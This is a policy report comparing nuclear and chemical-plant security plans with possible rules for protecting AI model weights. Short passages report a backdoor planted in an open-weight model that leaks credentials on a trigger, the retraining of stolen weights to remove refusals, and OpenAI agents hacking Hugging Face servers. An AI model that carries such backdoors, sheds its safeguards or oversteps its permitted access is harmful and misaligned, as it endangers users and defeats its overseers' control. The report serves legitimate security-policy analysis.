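# Nuclear and Chemical Security Plans as Precedents for Protecting AI Model Weights

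## Why governments require security plans against theft

In a security plan, the operator of a dangerous site explains how it will stop people from stealing or sabotaging what it holds. Governments have long required such plans from companies that hold nuclear material, and for some years the United States also required them from high-risk chemical plants. A regulator reviews the plan, and inspectors visit to check whether the site matches it. Developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models now have legal duties to protect their models' weights, the files that hold what a model has learned. Some researchers have looked to the nuclear and chemical rules for ways to make those duties stricter.

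The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Security of Nuclear Material in Transport* distinguishes theft for building a nuclear explosive from theft that could lead to dispersal, in which someone scatters the material and exposes people to radiation. Only certain materials, in sufficient quantity, can be used to make a bomb, and nuclear rules reserve their strictest protection for those.

Dangerous chemicals are a more varied group. *Homeland Security and the Private Sector* (Farmer, 2004), a paper for the US Congressional Budget Office, singled out ammonia and chlorine, which are used in refrigeration and water purification and are poisonous in industrial concentrations. Even small volumes of highly toxic substances could spread through air or water and reach many people. Nitrate fertiliser, sold by thousands of farm suppliers, can be the key ingredient of a bomb. But Farmer expected fires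 and explosions to hurt relatively few people even in a worst case, because the damage stays close to the site, and thought most stores of ammonia and chlorine were too small to endanger many.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A large model has billions of them, and together with the model's architecture (the structure that the numbers fill) they determine how it responds to any input. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and needs only the architecture and the computing power to run the model. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an expert might infer it from them. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand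 tokens (about 750 words).

Model weights do not poison or irradiate people, as chemical and nuclear materials can. The danger is that a capable model could help someone plan an attack, so it varies with the model. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), cites two warnings from developers. Anthropic said in 2025 that it could not rule out that its latest Claude model could aid the development of biological weapons. Google tightened its security after judging that a Gemini model was approaching the point where it could assist damaging cyberattacks. Both companies were making precautionary judgements about their own products, not reporting harm that had occurred.

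### Theft, misuse, accident and sabotage

Most people use leading models through their developers' online services, and some misuse them there. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. It could do this partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees.

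Theft of the weights removes the developer's control over how the model is used. The thief can run the model on other machines, where the developer cannot monitor use or ban users, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Microsoft and NVIDIA described a similar loss of control in a joint paper on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), they warned that whoever holds the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, and that the provider can no longer enforce its own safeguards everywhere. A thief with a stolen copy has the same ability to change the model. RAND points out that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it. The case for security plans therefore concerns models that developers keep closed.

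Distillation falls between misuse and theft. A rival sends a model a very large number of queries and trains its own model on the answers, copying some of the capability without accessing the weight file. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based AI firms of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Securing the weights does little to prevent distillation, because the queries come through the model's normal interface. Still, the boundary between misuse and theft is blurred. RAND's study of weight security covers "mimicry" of weights alongside theft and copying, but leaves out misuse of legitimate access.

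The IAEA factsheet *Nuclear Safety and Security* (2023) notes that nuclear safety and nuclear security share the aim of protecting people, property and the environment from radiation. Security deals with theft, sabotage and other malicious acts, whereas accidents involve no adversary. The same distinction applies to AI. In 2026 OpenAI's own agents, programs that act on a model's output with little supervision, hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even a perfect defence against theft would not have prevented this, because OpenAI still held its weights.

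Like theft, sabotage involves an adversary, but a saboteur attacks the target where it is. For a chemical plant that means releasing the gas on site, and for a model it means tampering with the weights. Tampering can be cheap. Help Net Security reports that researchers at ProjectDiscovery, a security company, used a public dataset and one rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in a small open-weight model from Alibaba. When the trigger appeared, the model gave away a project's credentials. A single plan can cover sabotage and theft, but the two call for different defences. Guards can prevent a theft by stopping the thief on the way out, but a saboteur can do the damage without leaving the site.

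### Why an owner may protect too little

Governments normally leave security to owners. According to Schneier in *Economics, Not Apathy, Exposes Chemical Plants To Danger*, this practice assumes that the owner understands the risks best and is the one who loses if security fails. The second assumption is shaky for dangerous materials. In *Statement of Peter R. Orszag* (2003), his testimony to the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks, the economist argued that loose security at a chemical facility or biological laboratory can let terrorists steal what they need, while the facility generally suffers none of the harm because the attack may happen elsewhere.

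Suppose a security measure costs a company $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a theft by one percentage point. If a theft would cost the company $50 million, the measure saves it an average of $500,000 a year, so a rational company will decline it. If the theft would also cost other people $2 billion, the measure saves the company and everyone else combined an average of $20.5 million a year. In general, a company will buy a measure that costs *c* and lowers the chance of theft by *d* only when *d* × *L* exceeds *c*, where *L* is the company's own loss. The public would want the measure whenever *d* × (*L* + *H*) exceeds *c*, where *H* is the harm to everyone else. The larger *H* is relative to *L*, the more worthwhile measures a rational company will skip.

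Bankruptcy and the prospect of a bailout shrink *L* further. Orszag explained that because bankruptcy caps what owners can lose, a firm that a moderate attack would ruin has little reason to pay for protection against a severe one. Firms may also spend less on security because they expect a government bailout, like the one US airlines received after September 11.

Figures for *H* are scarce, and the best-known ones describe nuclear accidents. Farmer reports more than $2 billion in private losses from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. He also cites a Sandia National Laboratories study of an extreme release from a reactor near Philadelphia, which put the cost at about $200 billion, with 75,000 deaths within a year. The study assumed the worst weather and no emergency response, and some industry experts saw little danger, so its figure is closer to an upper limit than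 a forecast. Still, it shows how far harm to the public could exceed the owner's potential losses.

Mitch and colleagues compared security regimes in several industries and traced the American nuclear and chemical rules to the prevention of catastrophe, because a firm may not have enough reason to invest in security when a breach would hurt outsiders more than the firm. They note that more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a chemical site. Dieterle and Zaiac make a similar case in *R Sheet on Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, published by the R Street Institute, a market-minded think tank that is generally wary of regulation. They write that chemical firms have incomplete incentives to account for national security and that federal regulation is an appropriate response.

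Economists qualify this argument. Kirschner, Levy and Cordes observe that a private owner who hardens a target can push the threat onto somebody else, in which case one owner's spending harms another. Orszag thought that controls on dangerous materials largely avoid this problem, because certain attacks cannot happen anywhere without the materials. That holds only if every holder of the material is secure, which is a reason for a rule that binds the whole industry. He also warned that a regulator may set the standard at the wrong level and that firms will have little reason to exceed it. He thought this danger was greatest in innovative, fast-changing markets, and AI is clearly such a market.

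The weights are the product of AI developers' largest investments, so *L* is high for the developers themselves. Mitch and colleagues set out the argument that this is enough to make them protect the weights, because leading developers have published security commitments and have the money and skill to carry them out. They also note that companies racing one another may see security as slowing them down, especially if they believe that rivals are neglecting it, and that former employees have described a lax approach at some laboratories. The dispute is mainly about the most capable thieves. Developers will pay for defence against criminals and competitors for commercial reasons, but defence against a foreign intelligence service costs far more, and much of the benefit goes to people who are not their customers or shareholders.

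### The argument from precedent

The case for treating weights like nuclear material or dangerous chemicals rests on four premises.

1. Whoever steals the item can use it to cause mass harm.
2. The owner bears little of that harm.
3. A plan that the state requires and checks reduces theft.
4. Model weights resemble nuclear material and dangerous chemicals in the respects that make the first three premises true.

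The conclusion is that governments should put weights under the same kind of regime.

The claim that theft could cause mass harm rests on physics for nuclear material, but for model weights it is partly a forecast. It holds for weights only if a stolen copy would give an attacker substantially more help than published models and ordinary research already provide. Mitch and colleagues therefore write that strict government rules may be justified if policymakers believe frontier AI could one day do catastrophic damage, but that a more measured view of the risk points towards industry schemes or voluntary partnerships.

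Writing a security plan makes an operator look for weaknesses and commit to particular measures, and the finished plan gives an inspector something to compare with the site. Checking the site against the plan matters as much as writing it. Mitch and colleagues conclude from American experience that firms comply less fully without independent verification, and cite health-care and defence contractors whose audits contradicted their own assurances.

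For the precedent to support requiring security plans for model weights, weights must resemble nuclear material in three ways. They must be dangerous in a thief's hands, as plutonium is. The damage from theft must fall mostly on outsiders. And the methods that keep material inside a fence, or adapted versions of them, must also keep a file inside a network. Weights could meet the first two conditions and fail the third, in which case the precedent would show that governments have reason to act, but not that a security plan is the right tool. The four premises also leave out cost, so someone could accept them all and still think the regime too expensive for what it prevents.

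### Three ways to write a rule

A government that requires security must decide how much to dictate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors and nuclear materials, defined the usual terms in a white paper issued with its *Staff Requirements* (1999). A prescriptive rule specifies features or actions that the operator must adopt. A performance-based rule sets a measurable result and leaves the method to the operator. A risk-informed rule directs effort to the greatest dangers, using estimates of what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be, along with other factors such as engineering judgement.

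The NRC has used skydiving to explain three kinds of regulation. A performance-based law would require only that every parachute open above 5,000 feet. A prescriptive law would require a specific device, such as a rip cord or an automatic opener. A risk-informed law would require each skydiving company to assess its own operation and deal with the main causes of accidents, so one company might fit automatic openers and another might improve its training.

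In security, the choice between prescriptive and flexible rules often depends on how much sites differ. Mitch and colleagues describe a university building that stores high-risk chemicals for research. A rule requiring a perimeter fence would mean fencing an open campus, when controlling who enters the building would work better. Prescriptive rules are easier to follow and enforce, but one security expert told them that firms tend to treat such rules as a checklist and assume that they are secure. Flexible rules require more from operators, who must identify their own weaknesses and explain their choices, usually in a security plan, and from regulators, who need staff able to tell a good plan from one that only sounds good. Regimes often combine different types of rule. The American chemical programme used a risk test to decide which sites it covered and then held those sites to performance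 standards.

The white paper lists conditions for a performance-based approach, and two of them are hard to meet for theft. Performance must be measurable, and a failure to meet the standard must not in itself create an immediate safety concern. A pump test meets both conditions, because it gives a measurable result and the licensee can repair a failed pump before anyone needs it. A theft of weapon-usable material is itself the disaster that regulators are trying to prevent, so they cannot judge a site by counting its thefts. They have to test the defence in advance, which requires deciding what kind of attacker it should be able to defeat.

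## How nuclear material is protected: categories, plans and the international convention

American nuclear security rules start from what nuclear material a thief could steal. The NRC's rules are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), where Part 73 covers physical protection and Part 74 requires licensees, the companies and institutions that hold NRC licences, to account for their material.

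### Categories of material

The rules apply to "special nuclear material", which means plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium with a raised share of uranium-233 or uranium-235. Some of it is "strategic" because a thief could make it into a bomb most easily. Strategic material consists of plutonium, uranium-233 and the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, where that isotope makes up at least 20 percent of the total. The NRC converts a site's strategic material into a single number:

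grams = (grams of uranium-235) + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

A total of 5,000 or more is a "formula quantity", also called Category I in the NRC's *Formula quantity* glossary entry. Section 73.2 of the rules sets the same threshold in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

Suppose a plant holds 3 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 1 kg of plutonium. The total is 3,000 + 2.5 × 1,000 = 5,500, so the strictest rules, those for Category I, apply. Neither material would reach the threshold alone. Because the formula adds them, an operator cannot stay below Category I by dividing its stock between materials. The formula multiplies plutonium and uranium-233 by 2.5 because a bomb needs less of them than of uranium-235.

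Section 73.2 also defines two lower categories. For a site that holds only one kind of material, the thresholds are as follows.

| | Plutonium or uranium-233 | Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 10–20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more | never |
| Category II | over 500 g, under 2 kg | over 1 kg, under 5 kg | 10 kg or more |
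| Category III | over 15 g, up to 500 g | over 15 g, up to 1 kg | over 1 kg, under 10 kg |

The Category I thresholds are well below 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, the amounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats as roughly enough for a first bomb. The margin allows for a thief who steals from several sites. Part 73 relaxes its requirements for material so radioactive that a few unshielded hours beside it could kill, because the radiation makes the material harder to handle and steal.

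### The plan and the licence

Nuclear power reactors and plants that hold Category I material must have an approved security plan. Applicants for a licence to hold Category II material, or 10 kg or more of Category III material, must also submit one. Only two commercially owned American plants hold Category I material, one in Lynchburg, Virginia, and the other in Erwin, Tennessee. Both make fuel for naval reactors. The Department of Energy protects the nuclear weapons sites under its own orders.

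A reactor operator's security plan consists of four documents. The physical security plan describes barriers, alarms, searches and guards. The training and qualification plan covers what the guards must be able to do. The safeguards contingency plan sets out who decides what, and who goes where, when an alarm sounds or an attack begins. The cybersecurity plan covers protection of the computers that safety, security and emergency response depend on.

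The rules determine much of a Category I plant's security plan, which must show how the operator will meet them in its own buildings. The operator must keep the material in a "material access area" inside a larger protected area, so that anyone entering from outside has to pass at least three physical barriers. Alarms must cover the space between the two perimeter fences. Staff leaving the material access area normally go through two separate searches for hidden material, because an employee could steal it a little at a time.

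The applicant submits its security plan with the licence application, and the NRC reviews it before granting the licence. The licence requires the operator to follow the plan. If the operator does not, the NRC can fine it, order changes or, in extreme cases, stop its operations.

Plans must change as sites and threats change. An operator needs the NRC's advance approval for any change that would make its plan less effective. It can make other changes at once and report them afterwards. This spares the NRC from approving every new camera, but it means the operator is the first to judge whether a change weakens security. Inspectors can later disagree, and they also test some defences with mock attacks.

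The plans would help an attacker, so the NRC restricts access to them as Safeguards Information, a legal category for sensitive but unclassified details of how a site protects itself. Readers need a background check and a reason to know. Under the current rules, licensees may store this information only on computers with no network connection. Of the nuclear rules, these are the closest precedent for protecting model weights, because they protect files.

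### Accounting for the material

Guards and fences might not stop an employee who takes a few grams at a time, so Part 74 requires operators to know how much material they have. Basic reporting and record-keeping start at one gram of uranium-235, uranium-233 or plutonium. The eCFR lists further accounting rules for holders of formula quantities, who must be able to notice quickly if five "formula kilograms" disappear from one stage of their process. It defines a formula kilogram as 1,000 grams calculated with the Category I formula, so the alarm threshold equals the Category I threshold.

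The central calculation is the inventory difference:

inventory difference = (beginning stock + additions − removals) − measured ending stock

A plant that starts with 50,000 grams of nuclear material, receives 10,000 and ships 12,000 should have 48,000. If staff measure 47,985, the 15-gram difference may be due to material stuck in pipes, slightly inaccurate scales or theft. A single small difference proves little, but repeated differences in the same direction give investigators a reason to look for a thief. This method works only when theft reduces the amount left, and copying a file leaves the original intact.

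### Detection, delay and response

A physical protection system must detect an intruder, delay the intruder and bring armed responders in time. Detection includes assessment, in which someone checks, often by camera, that an alarm is real. Barriers provide delay, but that delay counts only after detection, because until then no responders are on the way.

Sandia National Laboratories, which develops security methods for the US government, has long taught the standard formula for a system's effectiveness:

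*P*(effectiveness) = *P*(interruption) × *P*(neutralisation)

Interruption means responders arrive before the thief has finished. Neutralisation means they then defeat the thief. If the chance of interruption is 0.9 and the chance of neutralisation is 0.8, effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the system would stop 72 of every 100 such attacks.

The chance of interruption depends on where the alarms are. Consider an invented site where responders need 400 seconds to arrive.

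| Thief's step | Time needed | Time left when the step begins | Chance of detection as the step begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the outer fence | 30 s | 600 s | 0.5 |
| Cross the yard | 30 s | 570 s | none |
| Break through the building wall | 120 s | 540 s | 0.5 |
| Cut into the vault | 300 s | 420 s | 0.6 |
| Collect the material and leave | 120 s | 120 s | 0.99 |

An alarm at the fence, wall or vault door leaves responders more than 400 seconds. The sensor inside the vault is excellent, but it leaves them only 120 seconds, which is too little time to stop the theft. If the alarms work independently, the chance that the fence, wall and door alarms all miss the thief is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, which gives the 0.9 chance of interruption above.

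Now suppose the responders take 450 seconds. The vault-door alarm then comes too late, so the chance of interruption falls to 0.75 and effectiveness to 0.6. Making the vault door take another minute to cut would restore the original effectiveness, because it adds delay after the alarm. The same delay at the outer fence would not, because the thief would still have only 420 seconds of work left on reaching the vault.

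Analysts have to repeat the calculation for every plausible path and judge the site by the weakest one, because a determined attacker will look for it. An employee with a key may pass several alarms without setting them off. The chance of neutralisation depends on how many attackers come and what they carry, so a figure of 0.72 holds only for a specified threat.

### The rewriting of the American rules

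On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise all its regulations, and its security rules in particular, to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks". Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* gives the deadlines as nine months for proposals and eighteen for final rules, which would be February and November 2026. The agency published its main security proposal in June 2026, about four months late, and accepted comments until 27 July.

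The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would replace many detailed requirements with performance standards. Its main changes to the parts of the regime described here follow.

| Subject | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Required confidence in protection | "high assurance" | "reasonable assurance" |
| Armed responders at a reactor | at least ten | a number based on the site's own defence |
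| Review of a reactor's security programme | every 24 months | at intervals based on risk |
| Audit of a reactor's staff-vetting programme | every 24 months | every 36 months |
| Reports of changes to plans for separate spent-fuel stores that do not weaken them | within 2 months | within 12 months |
| Safeguards Information on computers | standalone machines only | viewing over a network, with specified controls |

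The agency treats the new wording on assurance as a clarification. Its commissioners decided in 2016 that "high assurance" in security meant the same as "reasonable assurance" in safety, and that the rules should not be read as requiring zero risk. The change on armed responders goes further, because it would let an operator rely on the police or other off-site forces for its whole armed response if the commissioners approved in advance. This could lengthen the response time in the formula, and the operator would have to show that its barriers and alarms made up for the delay.

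Under an NRC proposal, some reactors could be exempt from most physical protection rules. Their operators would have to show that no attack within the officially defined threat could cause a radiation release above set limits, even with no guards, alarms or emergency action to prevent it. The NRC mainly has new reactor designs in mind. The exemption makes sense for sabotage, but a safer reactor does not make its fuel less useful to a thief. The proposal keeps separate requirements for protecting nuclear material and Safeguards Information at such sites.

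The proposal would both add and remove requirements for Category II material. The existing rules date from 1979. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered extra measures for fuel plants with Category I or Category III material, but it developed none for Category II, which only research and other non-power reactors held at the time. New reactor designs that use uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent will bring more Category II material into commercial use. The proposal would require prompt detection, measures to delay bulk theft, and an analysis of each site's conditions. Existing licensees could keep their current approved plans.

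The NRC estimates that the changes would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, with nearly all of the savings going to industry. Chairman Ho Nieh said in the NRC announcement that the old rules reflected past threats and technologies. *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised reactor security, argued that owners could "dramatically weaken" their protection and that the purpose was to save them money. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026), by the group's director of nuclear power safety, argued that the agency raised its standards after 2001 despite industry resistance, then spent a decade making concessions.

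The savings estimate supports the critics' view of who benefits, but it does not show how much security would be lost. Operators would still have to detect, assess, interdict and neutralise attackers, and the NRC would still approve new applicants' plans and inspect existing sites. The effect on security depends on how rigorously NRC staff question each operator's own analysis, which is harder to check than whether ten armed responders are on duty.

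The security proposal is part of a larger programme. In February 2026 the agency dropped three unfinished security rules, one of them first proposed in 2007, and gave the executive order as one reason, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026). In April it proposed changes to the rules for certain radioactive sources in the NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026). Those categories rank 16 radioactive materials and are unrelated to the bomb-material categories above. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026) reported that a separate proposal on fuel plants, also from June, includes a new exemption in the physical protection rules.

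The agency's final rules that autumn covered other subjects. An October rule dealt with using data from government demonstration reactors, and ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes it as the first major change to reactor regulations under the order. A November rule sped up licensing hearings, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Another November rule narrowed the work of the NRC's expert advisory committee. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the accompanying notice treats threat assessment and physical security as outside the committee's reviews. The June security text was a proposal, so the older requirements still bind operators until the agency issues a final version.

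### The international convention

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM) opened for signature in 1980 and took effect in 1987. It covers material in peaceful use but not military stocks, which hold most of the world's weapon-usable material. The original text required states to protect material only during international transport. States had to meet set levels of protection for each category of material and refuse exports or imports without assurances that the material would be protected on the way. The treaty's Category I thresholds for a single material are the same as the American ones, at 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

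The criminal provisions always covered material in domestic use and storage as well. Article 7 requires each party to make it a crime to steal nuclear material, obtain it by fraud or demand it by threats. It also covers possessing or using the material without authority in a way likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage to property. A party that finds a suspect on its territory must extradite that person or submit the case to its own prosecutors. Parties must also name a contact point, share information after a theft and help recover the material if the affected state asks.

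In 2005, states agreed an Amendment that extended the duty of protection to domestic use, storage and transport, and to nuclear facilities. It added sabotage to the crimes covered by the Convention and set out twelve Fundamental Principles. Under these, a state should, among other things, have an independent regulator, make licence holders primarily responsible for security, base protection on its current assessment of the threat, follow a graded approach and keep sensitive details confidential. The Amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the parties, so it did not take effect until May 2016. More than 160 states have joined the Convention, but the Amendment binds only the more than 130 that have accepted it.

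The amended treaty gives its members wide discretion. Responsibility for protection within a country "rests entirely with that State", and states apply the Fundamental Principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Parties must inform the IAEA of their laws implementing the treaty, but international inspectors have no right to visit sites and check their security. The IAEA's compulsory nuclear inspections are required by other agreements and mainly check whether a state has diverted material to weapons, rather than how well the material is protected against theft.

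In March 2022 the parties to the Amendment met in Vienna for their first review conference and concluded that the treaty remained adequate. Russian troops had seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant earlier that month. The Convention offered little help there because it does not govern the actions of armed forces during an armed conflict, which fall under the laws of war. A majority of parties can call another review conference, but not until 2027, five years after the last one.

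The IAEA gives detailed advice on protection in a document called INFCIRC/225, first issued in the 1970s and last revised in 2011. It recommends measures for each category of material, from controlled access to guards and response forces. The recommendations do not bind states by themselves, but supplier countries can make them a condition of trade. American export rules, for example, require recipient countries to provide protection at least comparable to INFCIRC/225, whether or not a treaty obliges them to.

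A state can also invite an advisory mission through the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service. Foreign specialists read the country's laws, interview officials, visit sites and compare what they find with INFCIRC/225 and the Convention. They then give the government a confidential report with nonbinding recommendations. The service has completed roughly a hundred missions since the mid-1990s, including one to the United States in 2013. Confidentiality and the need for an invitation make it easier for governments to admit foreign experts to sensitive sites, but a government with something to hide can avoid review by not inviting a mission.

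### What the theft record shows

The IAEA has collected reports of lost, stolen and smuggled radioactive material since 1993. It counted 4,626 incidents up to the end of 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), and judged 359 of them likely to involve trafficking or malicious use. Only 14 percent of all incidents involved nuclear material. The American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports 730 thefts or attempted thefts, of which almost 55 percent, or about 400, happened during authorised transport. The material is still missing in more than 59 percent of those transport cases, or around 240.

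Most of the stolen items were radioactive sources from industry or medicine, which thieves may take for their scrap or resale value. In its summary of the 2024 figures, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) reported 20 thefts, 18 of them involving industrial sources in the two least dangerous classes.

Cases involving bomb material are much rarer. IAEA (2019) listed 12 confirmed trafficking incidents with highly enriched uranium and two with plutonium between 1993 and 2018. *Illicit Trafficking*, by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports nearly 20 known cases of unauthorised possession, which together involved almost 20 kg. No single case involved enough material for a bomb. Physics Today reports that most seizures of potentially weapon-usable material involved grams, and that the last one measured in kilograms was in 1994.

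These figures are weak evidence that strict protection works. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are scarce and dangerous to sell, so thefts would be uncommon even under mediocre security. States report voluntarily, and only 34 of the 145 participating countries reported any incidents in 2025. The IAEA does not know how many sales succeeded. The figures do show that the typical trafficker is an opportunist who wants money and often plans badly. They are less useful for judging what a well-funded intelligence service could do.

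### Which parts of the treaty could apply to weights

The treaty's criminal offences would be the easiest provisions to adapt. Copying weights without permission, obtaining them by fraud and extorting them from a developer all have counterparts in Article 7. Much of this conduct is already illegal. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime requires its parties to outlaw unauthorised access to computers and to cooperate in prosecutions. A common offence of knowingly receiving or running stolen weights would add more, because it would cover buyers who took no part in the break-in. The nuclear treaty already covers some people who merely possess stolen material, but only where death, serious injury or substantial damage is likely. Prosecutors would find that likelihood much harder to prove for stolen weights.

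The duty to extradite or prosecute would help against employees and criminal gangs, who might otherwise flee to a country with no interest in the case. The Amendment also bars states from refusing extradition on the ground that the crime was political, which would matter for weights because governments have traditionally regarded espionage as a political offence. But the duty works only when the state holding the suspect wants the thief prosecuted. Governments generally want nuclear smugglers prosecuted, because stolen plutonium threatens them all. A government that sent its own hackers to steal a rival's model would be unlikely to hand them over, and RAND's study of weight security lists the most capable states among the attackers that developers face.

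Cooperation after a theft of model weights would need a purpose other than recovery. Police can end the danger from a theft of uranium by finding and returning it, but if they seized one copy of a model, they could not know that it was the last. A contact point in each government could still warn others that a dangerous model had been stolen and help trace where someone was running it. A warning could also give companies time to fix weaknesses that the model might exploit. These benefits depend on speed and on developers being willing to report a theft that embarrasses them.

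Graded categories also make sense for weights, because some models would be far more dangerous than others if stolen, but it is difficult to find a scale for ranking them. An operator and an inspector who measure the same plutonium will get nearly the same answer, and 2 kg of it will be as dangerous next year. The computing power used to train a model is also measurable, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Tests of dangerous capabilities are a better guide, but their results depend on the testers' skill, and later methods may reveal abilities that the first testers missed. A government could still set categories on this basis, as long as it reviewed each model's category when the evidence changed.

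## How chemical sites were protected: tiers, site security plans and the 2023 lapse

Nobody in the United States may hold weapon-usable nuclear material without a licence, so the NRC already knows which sites it has to protect. Dangerous chemicals, however, are ordinary goods, so the government first had to find out who held them. *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) estimate that about 45,000 American facilities made, used or stored hazardous chemicals in 2023.

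In 2006 Congress told DHS to set security standards for the riskiest of these facilities. The department issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) the next year, and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later ran the programme. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023. The eCFR's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) still listed the regulations in August 2026, as Title 6, Part 27, but CISA cannot enforce them.

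### Which sites had to report

An appendix to the regulations listed more than 300 "chemicals of interest". Each had a separate threshold quantity for each danger it posed, chiefly release, theft and sabotage. CISA's *CFATS* factsheet gives the threshold for chlorine as 2,500 pounds for a toxic release and 500 pounds for theft. The theft figure is presumably lower because a thief can take the gas to a crowded place. The threshold for some chemical-weapon agents was 100 grams, and a site had to count its stocks of all these agents together, much as the NRC's formula adds plutonium to uranium.

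Ammonium nitrate is a fertiliser that bomb-makers also use. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* flyer sets the theft threshold for the solid form at 2,000 pounds, in any mixture that is at least 33 percent ammonium nitrate. A hypothetical farm-supply dealer with fifty 50-pound bags would have exceeded it, with 2,500 pounds. Only material in transport packaging counted towards a theft threshold, so the same weight loose in a bin would not have counted. The rule focused on packages that a thief could easily load and drive away, although loose fertiliser could be stolen too.

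The dealer then had 60 days to complete an online survey called the Top-Screen, which asked what chemicals the site held and in what amounts. A company officer, or someone the officer chose, had to vouch for the answers. DHS could only pursue companies it knew about. If one of them ignored a request for information, DHS could presume the site was high-risk, order the company to report, and eventually fine it or shut it down.

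An explosion in West, Texas, exposed this weakness. On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser dealer set off its stock of ammonium nitrate, killing 15 people and injuring more than 200. The company had told Texas officials about the fertiliser but had never filed a Top-Screen. The case shows that a register built on self-reporting can miss a site that another part of government has on file, though it is weak evidence about protection against theft because nobody stole anything. President Obama responded with an executive order telling federal agencies to coordinate better with one another and with the states on chemical safety and security.

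Congress had also deliberately excluded public water systems, wastewater treatment works, port facilities under maritime security law, sites owned or operated by the Defense and Energy Departments, and sites regulated by the NRC. Other security rules covered some of these. Water systems were the most awkward exclusion, because many purify water with chlorine.

### From the survey to an approved plan

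Most sites that filed a Top-Screen heard nothing further. In 2023 CISA classed about 3,200 facilities as high-risk, or 7 percent of the 45,000. The decision depended mainly on the quantity and concentration of their chemicals. CISA assigned each high-risk facility to one of four tiers, with Tier 1 for the highest risk. Suppose it provisionally put the fertiliser dealer in Tier 3.

| Step | What happened | Time limit in the regulations |
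|---|---|---|
| Top-Screen | The dealer reported its chemicals | 60 days after reaching the threshold |
| Security vulnerability assessment | The dealer analysed how an attacker might succeed | 90 days after DHS's notice |
| Site security plan | The dealer described its protective measures | 120 days after DHS's notice |
| Letter of Authorization | DHS judged the plan acceptable on paper | none |
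| Inspection and Letter of Approval | Inspectors visited, and DHS approved the plan | none |
| Next Top-Screen | The dealer reported again | two years after approval for Tiers 1 and 2, three years for Tiers 3 and 4 |

In the vulnerability assessment, the dealer had to identify its critical assets, describe threats from outsiders and employees, look for weaknesses, estimate the risk and compare possible remedies. DHS used the assessment to confirm or change the site's tier. The site security plan then had to address every weakness the assessment had found and show how the dealer would meet each applicable standard at the level required for its tier.

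A company could instead submit an "alternative security program", such as one written by its trade association or a state government, if DHS agreed that it gave equivalent protection. Tier 4 sites could use one in place of both the assessment and the plan, but sites in the other tiers still had to do the assessment.

DHS could reject a plan only by showing that it failed a standard, not because it lacked a particular measure. If the dealer kept its fertiliser in a locked steel store with an alarm, an inspector could not insist on a fence around the yard, but could ask whether anyone would respond to the alarm in time. Because this was a performance standard, it relied on the inspector's judgement.

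Approval made the plan binding. The dealer had to audit its own compliance every year, and CISA officials told GAO that inspectors were to return every two years. Inspectors normally gave 24 hours' notice and compared the site with its plan, whereas the NRC also stages mock attacks. A dealer that made a material change to its site or operations had 60 days to file a new Top-Screen.

When inspectors found a violation, DHS first had to order the company to correct it. If the company disobeyed, DHS could fine it up to $41,093 a day, under the latest version of the regulations, or order it to cease operations. The company could also take its case to a neutral official. Doing so normally suspended the order until the official ruled. This procedure protected companies from arbitrary inspectors, but it also meant that a site could neglect its security plan until it was caught, then avoid a fine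 by obeying the order.

### The eighteen standards

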